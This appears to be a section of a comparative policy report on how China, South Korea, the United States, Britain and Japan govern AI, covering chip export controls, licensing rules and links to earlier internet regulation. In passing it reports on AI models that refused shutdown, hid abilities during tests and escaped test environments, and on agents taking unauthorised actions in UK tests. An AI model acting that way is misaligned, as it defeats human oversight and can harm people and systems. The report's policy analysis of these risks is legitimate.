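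These policies help chipmakers at the expense of AI developers. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI companies, reportedly tried to train a model on Huawei chips in 2025 and went back to Nvidia chips after technical failures. A neo-mercantilist government wants both industries to succeed, and the label does not predict which one it will favour when their interests conflict.

China's official strategy emphasizes using AI at least as much as building it. The State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025 aims to bring AI into most of the economy, and HSF Kramer notes that it also calls for better models and more computing power. In November 2026 the state planning agency promised to focus on practical uses such as mining and disaster relief, according to Xinhua's *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026). The same month the industry ministry and five others named 34 factories as leading examples of smart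 manufacturing. Spreading AI is a developmentalist aim, but the largest identifiable sums go to the chip industry.

### Keeping AI technology at home

In October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). They include technologies for large models, AI agents and computing clusters. Until the list is final, companies must register with the ministry before selling or licensing any of these technologies to a foreign buyer. They must also register if the technology's owner comes under foreign control.

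The proposal would restrict exports of models with more than 2 trillion parameters, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). It has large exemptions. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026) reports that a company could still let foreigners use a restricted model over the internet, and would automatically get a permit to publish one as open source. The company would need an ordinary permit to install the model on a foreign customer's machines.

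The ministry says the controls are partly meant to keep AI under human control. That aim explains its proposed ban on exporting AI technology that writes and mutates malicious code. It doesn't explain the exemptions, because a developer can't take back a dangerous model after publishing it, but can more easily contain one installed for a single customer. The notice also covers solar panel technology, which poses no such danger but belongs to another of China's leading industries. According to CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), officials consulted the main companies before drafting the list. Commercial and strategic aims therefore explain most of the proposal better than safety does.

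### Political control or industrial policy?

China's filing system fits the neo-mercantilist prediction that entry rules will favour national firms. But a government that wanted only to silence its critics, an aim that belongs to none of the five styles, might have written much the same rules. The best evidence therefore comes from cases where silencing critics conflicts with building national industries.

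Several features of the system burden Chinese companies. They have to file too, whereas a purely protectionist rule would put the burden on foreigners. The 2024 technical document sorts risks into five groups, and the first is content that violates "core socialist values". The rules on AI companions restrict a popular product of Chinese start-ups. China Daily reports that they also ban content that incites subversion of state power. That ban has little to do with protecting lonely users from addiction.

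The Chinese government has also acted against its own national champions. In the Hinrich Foundation's *Asia and digital neo-mercantilism* (2022), Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, says Beijing's crackdown on Alibaba's financial business seemed aimed more at subordinating the company and protecting party control of finance than at fixing a market failure.

But officials have often loosened controls when they threatened to slow the industry. The first draft of the 2023 measures required everything a model generated to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. The final version asked for effective steps to improve accuracy and added the exemption for services not offered to the public. Regulators also narrowed several provisions of the companion rules after consultation, but made protections for children stricter, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners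 for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026).

The Chinese government says it wants both security and development. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, traces this position to a 2014 statement by Xi that the two depend on each other. The 2023 measures likewise commit the state to giving them equal weight. Mueller's definition of neo-mercantilism links industrial policy to national security and state power, so it fits China easily. This report's narrower definition requires that building national firms come first.

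Political control better explains China's filing system, because officials test models' output and have relaxed the tests only where few members of the public would see it. Industrial aims better explain the chip policies. Fear of foreign back doors could account for a ban on Nvidia chips in sensitive data centres, but cheap electricity for users of Chinese chips looks like a subsidy to the chipmakers. The neo-mercantilist label therefore fits China's spending but not its rules for AI services, even though the prediction about those rules came true.

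### Official concern about loss of control

Chinese officials discuss the risk of losing control of AI more openly than most governments do. The main document is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (TC260, 2026), which the national cybersecurity standards committee published under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance. Preventing loss of control is one of its five principles. It describes reports of models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities during tests or escaped a test environment into real systems, and it warns that AI could begin to improve itself faster than people can anticipate.

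The framework also has a neo-mercantilist side. Its list of safety risks includes foreign governments cutting off supplies of chips and software.

Nothing in the framework or its previous version is legally binding. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) welcomed the previous version's recognition that criminals could misuse open models, but found the proposed countermeasures unsatisfying. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the regulator uses yearly updates to the framework to keep its influence without rushing into new binding laws. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 commits the state to strengthening AI risk monitoring and safety oversight, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. The commitment is general and leaves developers' duties to later rules.

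China's main binding rules require a chatbot to pass a test on forbidden political questions, but they don't require developers to check before release whether a model resists shutdown, deceives its testers or could break into a power station's computers. This may change, as AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) says officials are planning standards that would cover AI from development to use, though it gives no date.

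### South Korea's internet before 2015

South Korea planned its broadband network as a national project when it had about 11 personal computers for every hundred people. Lovelock lists a $57.9 billion programme to install the network by 2010. The government lent telephone companies money to build it and paid for computer classes for housewives and older people. By the early 2000s, South Korea had one of the highest rates of broadband use in the world. This fits the developmentalist style, the second-best label for South Korea.

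The case for calling South Korea neo-mercantilist depends more on standards and software. From 2005 to 2009 the government required internet-capable mobile phones to carry WIPI, a software platform developed domestically. Apple's iPhone did not go on sale there until late 2009, after the rule had ended. Two domestic portals, Naver and Daum, dominated search, email and news. They owed much of that to good Korean-language services, but some national rules also kept competitors weak.

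South Korea's control of map data is an example. Taking detailed maps out of the country requires the government's permission, and officials refused Google's request in 2007, citing the risk of helping North Korea find targets. Google Maps consequently lacked driving directions in South Korea, while Naver and Daum offered them. Refusing Google was consistent with both security and industrial policy, so this case can't show which took priority.

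With the real-name rule, the government put control first. From 2007 large websites had to verify users' identities before letting them post, a measure meant to curb abuse and false rumours. In 2009 Google disabled uploads and comments on the Korean version of YouTube rather than comply. The Constitutional Court struck the rule down in 2012, finding no clear sign that illegal posts had decreased and noting that the rule had driven users from Korean sites to foreign ones.

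### The AI Basic Act

South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Prabhakar and colleagues describe the country's approach as a combination of development policy and a comprehensive AI law. The act itself contains both. It supports data centres, training data and small AI companies, and it places three main sets of duties on businesses:

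- Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, and label its output.
- Providers of "high-impact" AI, such as systems that screen job applicants or loan requests, must manage its risks and keep people in charge of it.
- Developers of the most powerful systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry.

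Korea's duties on powerful systems start at 10²⁶ calculations of training compute, ten times the EU's threshold, and apply only if the system also meets further criteria on how advanced and risky it is. By the same estimate used earlier for the EU, training a model that uses 30 billion parameters at a time on 10 trillion word fragments would take 1.8 × 10²⁴ calculations, about 2% of the Korean threshold. A Korean company could therefore build a large model and stay far below the threshold, so the strictest duties are more likely to fall on American developers.

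Enforcement is weak. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is trivial for a company that can afford to train such a model. The ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so that companies could prepare. A developer that neglects its safety duties would first be ordered to correct the problem, and could be fined only if it ignored the order.

The act still goes further on alignment than China's binding rules, because it requires developers of the largest systems to look for risks beyond forbidden speech. But Schwab and colleagues' survey found no binding duty to evaluate models there, so the act's risk assessment need not include tests that could reveal deception or resistance to shutdown.

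### Home-built models and imported chips

In August 2025 the South Korean government chose five teams to build "sovereign" foundation models with state-funded chips, data and staff. It planned to drop the weaker teams in stages and back about two winners. It wanted the models to reach at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models.

The first round of eliminations showed how seriously officials took independence. In January 2026 they dropped Naver, the country's largest portal, because its model included a trained component from Alibaba's Qwen. A government that only wanted cheap, useful AI would have had little reason to object to a free component that worked. The ministry also dropped the game company NC's AI business, leaving teams led by LG, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage.

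South Korea is much less strict about where its chips come from. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 chips to the government and to companies including Samsung and Hyundai. The government also supports local designers of AI chips, such as Rebellions and FuriosaAI. It initially required a planned national computing centre to use domestic chips, but the first tenders in 2025 attracted no bidders. Officials then dropped that requirement, along with a demand for majority public ownership, and a group led by Samsung's IT services company bid for the project.

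Imported chips don't necessarily hurt Korean industry, because Samsung and SK Hynix make the advanced memory that Nvidia's processors need. South Korea therefore earns money from chips that China tries to replace. The same neo-mercantilist aim can lead to opposite policies, depending on which part of the supply chain a country already controls.

### How the neo-mercantilist predictions scored

These scores are this report's own.

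| Outcome | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Hit: the largest identifiable sums go to Chinese chipmakers | Hit: state money backs Korean models and industry |
| Compute | Hit: the state funds domestic chips and discourages Nvidia's | Half-hit: it funds domestic chips and welcomes Nvidia's |
| Licensing | Hit: the filing system favours Chinese models in practice | Miss: no licence or registration duty for models |
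| Total | 3 out of 3 | 1.5 out of 3 |

The neo-mercantilist label scored 4.5 out of 6, and China is the first country so far to match all three predictions. A stricter scorer could give China only half a point for licensing, because foreign companies can file and American developers stay away for their own reasons. China's strategy score is also debatable, because much of the official plan is about using AI.

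South Korea is a simpler case of the prediction failing. Developers of the largest systems report to the ministry, and big foreign companies must name a local representative, but nobody has to register a model before releasing it.

Scoring the countries on their second-best labels adds little. As a developmentalist state, South Korea scores 0.5 out of 3, all of it for state-funded computing that mainly serves chosen teams. It scores zero on strategy because its strategy puts national firms first, and zero on licensing because it has a general AI law. As a culturist state, China earns a full point on licensing because its content rules protect morals and national honour as well as the party. There is too little evidence to score its other two outcomes under that label.

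### Links to the internet years

China has the clearest legal connection between internet and AI rules of any country examined so far. The regulator put in charge of online content in 2014 later wrote the AI measures, so the connection passes the hoop test on timing. The 2023 measures refer to the 2022 algorithm rules, which in turn cite the 2000 measures. The 2023 measures also repeat the 2000 bans on subverting state power and harming the nation. The reused text concerns speech, while the prediction for neo-mercantilist states concerned national firms, so it does not count as carry-over here. It would pass the smoking-gun test if China's style of internet regulation were labelled political control.

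The limits on foreign ownership of internet businesses are a better candidate for carry-over, since they protected Chinese companies in the 2000s and the 2023 measures apply foreign-investment law to AI services. But the ownership limits also keep online media within reach of Chinese officials, so they are only a possible case. The Cyberspace Administration's campaign against Nvidia is another possible case. The agency already regulated the internet and was now serving an industrial aim, but no known record connects the campaign to earlier internet policy.

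In South Korea, the science ministry is responsible for both the AI Basic Act and the sovereign model programme, and its predecessor handled internet policy before 2015. In a budget speech in November 2025, President Lee Jae-myung presented the government's "AI highway" as the successor to the information highway built under Kim Dae-jung, president from 1998 to 2003. But the sovereign model programme had begun three months before the speech, and Kim's network is remembered mainly for giving Koreans access to the internet. South Korea's hit on strategy is therefore also a possible case of carry-over.

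## Did internationalist states keep to shared rules?

Of the three countries labelled internationalist, the United Kingdom and Japan have mostly worked through shared rules on AI, and the United States mostly has not. The US government once urged other countries to let data and technology cross borders freely, but since 2022 it has restricted exports of AI chips. For 18 days in 2026, it also barred foreigners from using two American AI models.

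### America's case for an open internet

In 1996 Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. A newspaper can be sued over a libellous letter it prints, but a website generally can't be sued over a user's comment. American companies could therefore host posts from millions of people without checking each one.

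The Clinton administration took the same approach abroad. Its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, published in July 1997, asked governments to let private companies lead, keep rules few and predictable, and put no tariffs on anything delivered over the internet. In May 1998 members of the World Trade Organization agreed to a temporary ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions, which they later renewed many times.

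According to ITIF's *A U.S. Grand Strategy for the Global Digital Economy*, officials under Clinton and George W. Bush assumed that other countries would copy the American system because it was plainly better. When many did not, the Obama administration made a global open internet one of its main digital goals. In a January 2010 speech, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton called for a single internet with equal access for everyone, and the State Department paid for software that helped people get around censorship. This "internet freedom" agenda lost credibility after the 2013 Snowden leaks.

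Openness also suited American companies. Venturelli noticed in 2001 that trade policy was beginning to replace industrial policy in the United States. Washington could help its technology firms by opening foreign markets to them, which sounded better than subsidies and cost less.

### Encryption as a munition

In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition, and companies needed permission to export it. In practice they could sell mass-market products abroad only if the secret keys were no longer than 40 bits. Netscape therefore made two versions of its web browser, one with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for everyone else.

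A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) possible values. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke one in about eight days by trying values on a network of borrowed computers. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 (2¹⁶) times as long to break.

In November 1996, Clinton loosened the export rules for encryption by issuing an executive order, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (White House, 1996). The order moved some encryption products from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of civilian goods with military uses (The Encryption Compendium, *Executive Order 13026*, 1996). Companies could now export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys. In an accompanying memorandum, the White House (1996) argued that criminals and foreign powers could use encryption against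 Americans, but it also cited the encryption market's importance to the American economy. The government dropped most of the remaining limits in 2000.

An observer in 2014 who knew about these encryption controls would have had reason to expect that the United States might restrict another civilian technology if rivals could use it for military purposes. The internationalist label gives no reason to expect this. CoCom, the Cold War arrangement through which Western countries kept technology from the Soviet bloc, was an older precedent. Its members agreed on a common list of restricted technologies, whereas the United States set the encryption limits largely by itself.

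### Four years of chip controls

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes most American rules on chip exports. They have changed direction several times:

- **October 2022:** The bureau restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The limits applied to chips that combined high processing power with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version of an existing chip with slower links.
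- **October 2023:** The bureau stopped using link speed as a test, which caught the A800. It also extended the licence requirement to all 22 countries under an American arms embargo, and to companies based in those countries wherever they wanted the chips delivered, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20.
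- **January 2025:** In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, a licensing system for the whole world.
- **May 2025:** The Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule.
- **April to August 2025:** The government halted sales of the H20 to China and, Becher (2025), in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, reports, allowed them again three months later. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales.
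- **January 2026:** The bureau agreed to consider sales to China of the H200, a much more powerful chip, case by case.
- **November 2026:** A new rule limited the use of American chips by Chinese companies through data centres in other countries.

The diffusion rule was the most ambitious of these measures. It let 18 close allies buy chips fairly freely, capped sales to most other countries, and kept the ban on sales to countries under an arms embargo. The 18 allies included France, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Seven of the other countries in this report, including Singapore and Brazil, faced caps. The rule also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the rule's official aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries that accepted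 certain safety and security measures.

The US rule on advanced chips and AI diffusion would have been close to a set of worldwide rules for compute, written by one country. Companies had 120 days from publication to comply with most of it, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The Trump administration abandoned the rule two days before that period ended, after complaints from industry and allied governments.

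### Selling the H200

The January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), required exporters to show that sales to China would not delay American customers' orders. An exporter could ship to China no more than half as many of a given chip as it had sold for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory had to test each shipment. The Chinese buyer had to screen its customers, and the exporter had to list any remote users from eight places, including China and Russia.

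The rule was more lenient for Chinese companies at home than abroad. A company in Shanghai could receive H200s after a case-by-case review, but officials would normally refuse the same chips for its data centre in another country.

Chips made in Taiwan had to enter the United States for testing before going to China, and the US government charged a 25 per cent tariff on them. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so an import tariff was a convenient way to take a share of the sale.

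In July a Commerce Department official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but in November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips. By then China was restricting the trade more than the United States was. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, but that about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not let them in on a large scale.

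### Renting chips from abroad

A Chinese company can train a model on chips it doesn't own by renting them in another country and using them over the internet. The US Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power this way was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Someone abroad could use an American computer as long as they did not receive the software or other controlled technology itself. This internet-era rule was internationalist in spirit, since it let people use computers across borders even when the hardware could not be exported.

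The rule of 19 November 2026 narrows that exception. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the duty also applies when a data centre changes its customers after the chips arrive.

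"Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. The unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or roughly 15,800 units. The limit is therefore about 760 H200s, far fewer than developers use to train a frontier model. Operators can't avoid the limit by spreading the work over several linked sites, because the rule counts their combined performance.

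The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the bureau considers likely routes for smuggling. It exempts American companies there if the exporter reports on the sales. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, adds that the rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. Stan also reports that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence.

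The Bureau of Industry and Security still promised to promote American technology around the world when it announced the rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Unusually, it also said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had criticised the Commerce Department for acting too slowly against Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting chips. President Donald Trump suggested that Commerce might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). If so, the controls had become partly a matter for bargaining with Beijing.

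### Old controls and new ones

The table compares the two sets of American controls.

| | Encryption in the 1990s | AI chips since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| What the limit measured | Length of the secret key | Processing performance and, at first, link speed |
| Products made to fit the limit | Browsers with 40-bit keys | Nvidia's A800 and H20 |
| Main official fear | Enemies and criminals could hide their messages | China could build better weapons and surveillance |
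| Commercial objection | Foreign firms would take the market | Chinese chipmakers would take the market |
| When the government relaxed it | 1996 and 2000 | 2025 and 2026 |
| Main problem of enforcement | Anyone can copy software | Buyers can smuggle chips or rent them |

The two cases differ most in the last row. A programmer could email encryption software abroad or print the code in a book, whereas only a few factories can make the best AI chips, so chip controls have a better chance of working than encryption controls did.

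Critics doubt that the advantage is large enough. In *H200*, a comparison with export controls of the 1990s, Lewis argues that technology has since spread too widely for the United States to deny a rival meaningful military improvements. Controls can still make the rival's programmes more expensive and less capable. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom, finds that such regimes tend to expand, that enforcement weakens as they do, and that the Soviet Union obtained key technologies anyway. The American rules have expanded too, from covering one country's purchases in 2022 to covering data centres worldwide in 2026.

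### Federal rules on models

In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests, but he did not require them to get a licence. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and three days later ordered a new plan to strengthen American leadership in AI. Prabhakar and colleagues note that the resulting AI Action Plan of July 2025 has more than 90 actions covering innovation, infrastructure, government use and international policy. One is to sell allies complete packages of American chips, models and software.

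The US government came closest to licensing in June 2026. On 2 June Trump signed an order creating a voluntary review in which developers let officials examine a new model's hacking abilities for 30 days before release. The order explicitly ruled out licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export law to bar all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a possible way around their safeguards against cyberattacks.

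Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's staff. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that the department lifted the ban on 30 June after a review of the security concerns.

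Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, describe this as the first time the United States applied export controls to an AI model. They argue that other countries learned from it not to depend on American AI, and they point to foreign developers, including the Japanese company Sakana, that quickly advertised their models as free of that risk. Graylin and Rosenwasser oppose the controls in general, and a few advertisements are weak evidence of lost trust. But the episode showed that the US government could remove a released model from the world market overnight without a licensing law.

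President Trump's statements on AI risk changed during the autumn. In September he called the fear that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. In October he set up a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*. By early November he did not "mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*. Neither these statements nor the new force created a legal duty for developers.

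### States write the rules

California and New York have gone further than the federal government. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest of them must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. Schwab and colleagues cite research showing gaps in the law, which doesn't require developers to report near misses and has no way to combine related incidents that are each too small to report.

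New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety plans and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. Neither state makes a developer ask permission before releasing a model.

Federal politicians have tried to stop states from doing this. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year pause on state AI regulation, but the Senate removed the pause by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in August 2026. State laws don't count in this report's scores, but without them American developers would have almost no binding duties on severe risks.

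### Britain and the summits

The United Kingdom promoted an open internet. In November 2011 it hosted the London Conference on Cyberspace, where Foreign Secretary William Hague argued against giving governments control of the network. That year it also helped found the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of states that support human rights online. In 2012 it refused to sign a telecommunications treaty that would have given governments more say over the internet. The Snowden leaks damaged this record by showing that a British agency was tapping undersea cables.

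Britain used the same method for AI. In November 2023 it hosted governments and companies at Bletchley Park, where twenty-eight countries and the EU signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The declaration was easy to sign because it was not binding. The signatories included China and eleven of the thirteen countries in this report, all but Malaysia and Vietnam.

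At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies made voluntary safety commitments, and ten countries and the EU agreed to build a network of AI safety institutes. The later summits in Paris and New Delhi focused more on investment and sharing AI's benefits. Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, saying the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The United States objected to excessive regulation. A state can reject a weak text and still be internationalist, but Britain's refusal left it outside a widely accepted agreement.

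Its most lasting contribution is the AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025. The institute tests advanced models, often before release and with the developer's consent. In July 2026 it published an account of AI agents taking unauthorised actions against real systems and people during its tests. Schwab and colleagues report nineteen such events in ten test runs. Developers elsewhere can learn from these findings, though the institute has no power to stop a release.

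The UK has not adopted binding rules for frontier AI. The Labour Party promised before the 2024 election to regulate the handful of companies that build the most powerful models, and in the King's Speech that July, the government said it would seek appropriate legislation. By mid-August 2026 the UK still relied on its existing regulators, according to Prabhakar and colleagues. A private member's bill to create an AI authority, reintroduced in the House of Lords in 2025, did not have the government's support.

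The government has meanwhile spent heavily on growth. In June 2025 it set aside £2 billion for its AI plan, more than half of it for public computing, compared with the £100 million the institute began with.

### Japan from Okinawa to Hiroshima

South Korea signed the 2012 telecommunications treaty and Japan did not, which is early evidence of a difference between them. Earlier that year, Japan had agreed with the United States on trade principles that supported the free flow of data and opposed forcing companies to use local servers.

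Japan often pursued such agreements through the summits it hosted. At Okinawa in July 2000, leaders of the G8, a group of large economies, adopted a charter on the "global information society". They agreed that the private sector should lead, governments should avoid unnecessary regulation, and poorer countries needed help getting online. In 2019 Prime Minister Shinzo Abe proposed "data free flow with trust", which would let data cross borders if countries protected privacy and security. His proposal came too late to count as evidence for the label, but it continues the same policy.

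In May 2023 Japan used another summit, in Hiroshima, to begin talks on advanced AI among the G7 (the same group without Russia). By the end of October the G7 had produced eleven guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers. The code asks developers to test their models before and after release, report the models' limits, share information about incidents and protect model weights. Since 2025 companies have been able to publish answers to a common questionnaire run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Readers can compare the answers, but nobody verifies them. About twenty companies published answers in the first round, including OpenAI, Google and several Japanese firms.

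Japan's domestic law is similarly light. Prabhakar and colleagues explain that the AI Promotion Act of 2025 relies on guidance, requests for information and publicity, and has no penalties for companies. The government's guidelines for businesses incorporate the Hiroshima principles, so a Japanese developer faces much the same expectations at home as in other G7 countries. Japan also founded an AI safety institute in 2024.

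In November 2024 the Japanese government promised more than ¥10 trillion (about $65 billion) in support for chips and AI by 2030. It has funded both Rapidus, a company founded by Japanese firms to make advanced chips in Hokkaido, and a factory in Kumamoto run by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. ABCI 3.0, a public supercomputer for AI research, uses 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips. In July 2023 Japan restricted exports of 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, in line with the United States and the Netherlands. Some members of the US Congress want to compel Japan to match American restrictions more closely.

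### How the internationalist predictions scored

These scores are this report's own.

| Outcome | United States | United Kingdom | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Miss: American leadership comes first and shared standards are marginal | Half-hit: testing is one funded goal among several | Half-hit: shared standards are one funded goal beside chips |
| Compute | Miss: it imposes its own controls worldwide | Half-hit: it has no AI chip controls of its own but does not oppose American ones | Half-hit: it joined controls agreed with allies |
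| Licensing | Half-hit: no licence, and little use of shared standards | Hit: no licence, and it tests models with foreign partners | Hit: no licence, and it uses the Hiroshima principles |
| Total | 0.5 out of 3 | 2 out of 3 | 2 out of 3 |

The internationalist label scored 4.5 out of 9. The United States has the lowest total of the thirteen countries, although its label was marked firm. Good evidence about its internet policy did not help to predict its AI policy.

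The American licensing score is the most debatable. A stricter scorer could call the June 2026 directive a licence on national terms, because nobody could use the two models for 18 days, until officials changed their minds. It counts as an export ban here because it came after release and applied to one company. Japan's strategy score is also generous, because the country spends far more on chip subsidies than on standards.

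On their second-best labels, the three countries score a combined 3 out of 9. The United States scores higher as a neo-mercantilist state, with 1.5 out of 3. It gets a full point for compute because it funds domestic chip factories and in May 2025 warned companies worldwide that using Huawei's AI chips could break American law. It gets half a point for strategy because large factory grants went to TSMC and South Korea's Samsung as well as Intel. Japan scores 1 as a neo-mercantilist state for funding domestic chips and firms while welcoming foreign ones. The United Kingdom scores half a point as a culturist state because researchers used a public supercomputer in Bristol to build a Welsh-language model.

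### What came from the internet years

Japan is the best candidate for carry-over. The ministry that oversees telecommunications also led the work on the Hiroshima code, so the link passes the hoop test. In April 2023 the G7's digital ministers, meeting in Japan, covered free data flow, internet governance and AI in the same declaration. Officials may plausibly have extended an existing method to a new subject, but no known drafting record shows that they did, so Japan's results count as possible carry-over. The evidence for Britain is weaker, because hosting a conference is a common diplomatic tool and no known document connects Bletchley to the 2011 event.

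The clearest American reference to the internet concerns light regulation at home. In May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, who supported the pause on state laws, said that Congress should follow the approach it had taken with President Clinton in the internet's early years. Cruz drew this lesson in advance, as the smoking-gun test requires. But his aim was American growth and the predicted aim was shared rules, so his statement can't count as evidence for the prediction.

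Section 230 has not transferred well to AI either. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that courts are refusing to apply it to chatbots. The law protects a company from liability for other people's words, and a chatbot's answer is arguably the company's own.

The chip controls do have a documentary link to the 1990s, because the January 2026 rule on the H200 lists Clinton's 1996 encryption order among its legal authorities. The citation shows that officials used the same legal system, but it doesn't prove that they had encryption in mind, since it is standard in that part of the regulations and the main authority is a 2018 law. If the United States had been labelled by its export controls, this link would have been a better starting point for arguing that its earlier approach carried over to AI than anything in its open-internet record.

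### Principle or interest?

Sceptics say that the United States supported an open internet because it had the best internet companies. For most of the period, commercial interest and principle would have led to the same policies, so the useful evidence comes from cases where openness put the country at a disadvantage.

The US government gave up its formal authority over ICANN, which suggests some commitment to principle, because a purely self-interested state might have kept it. But the government lost little by giving it up. It had rarely used the authority to overrule anyone, and after the Snowden leaks, Russia and China could cite that authority as a reason to move control to the United Nations. However, in October 2023, American trade negotiators withdrew their support for global rules protecting free data flows, because the administration wanted more room to regulate large technology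 companies. Those companies objected, so commercial interest can't explain the decision, but a government committed to free data flows on principle would have found it hard to make.

Security explains the chip controls of 2022 and 2023 better than commercial interest does, as it did for encryption. The leading exporter of AI chips would gain from selling as many as possible, and Nvidia lobbied for permission to do so. Commercial interest explains more about Washington's decisions to relax controls. Washington eased the encryption rules after companies warned that they were losing sales, and the H200 deal followed months of lobbying and gave the government a share of the revenue.

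ITIF, which favours American technology companies, recommends a policy of "digital realpolitik" that explicitly puts American interests ahead of a harmonised global internet and works with allies when that helps. The 2026 chip rules come close to the advice to put American interests first, but their licence requirements for partners such as Singapore and Brazil fit less well with the advice to work with allies.

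Britain and Japan may support shared rules out of self-interest rather than greater principle. Neither country has a company that can match the leading American developers, and neither could impose its own rules on them. A common code gives both some influence over models built elsewhere, whereas the United States can act alone.

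## What else could explain the pattern?

The link between internet rules and AI policy is unproven in all thirteen countries, so the matches may have other causes. These could include a country's place in the AI supply chain, pressure from a great power, the type of regime, a change of government or imitation of foreign laws.

Comparing pairs of countries helps to test these rival explanations. If two countries regulate the internet in the same style but have different AI policies, something other than the style must account for the difference. If their styles differ but their AI policies are the same, the style may not have mattered. Each pair also differs in other ways, so a single comparison is only suggestive.

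### Position in the supply chain

Countries that host frontier developers or supply the best chips can set conditions that countries importing both models and chips usually have to accept. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, calls this "structural power", the political economist Susan Strange's term for the ability to shape the framework in which others act. Herrera makes a conceptual argument and does not test it with data.

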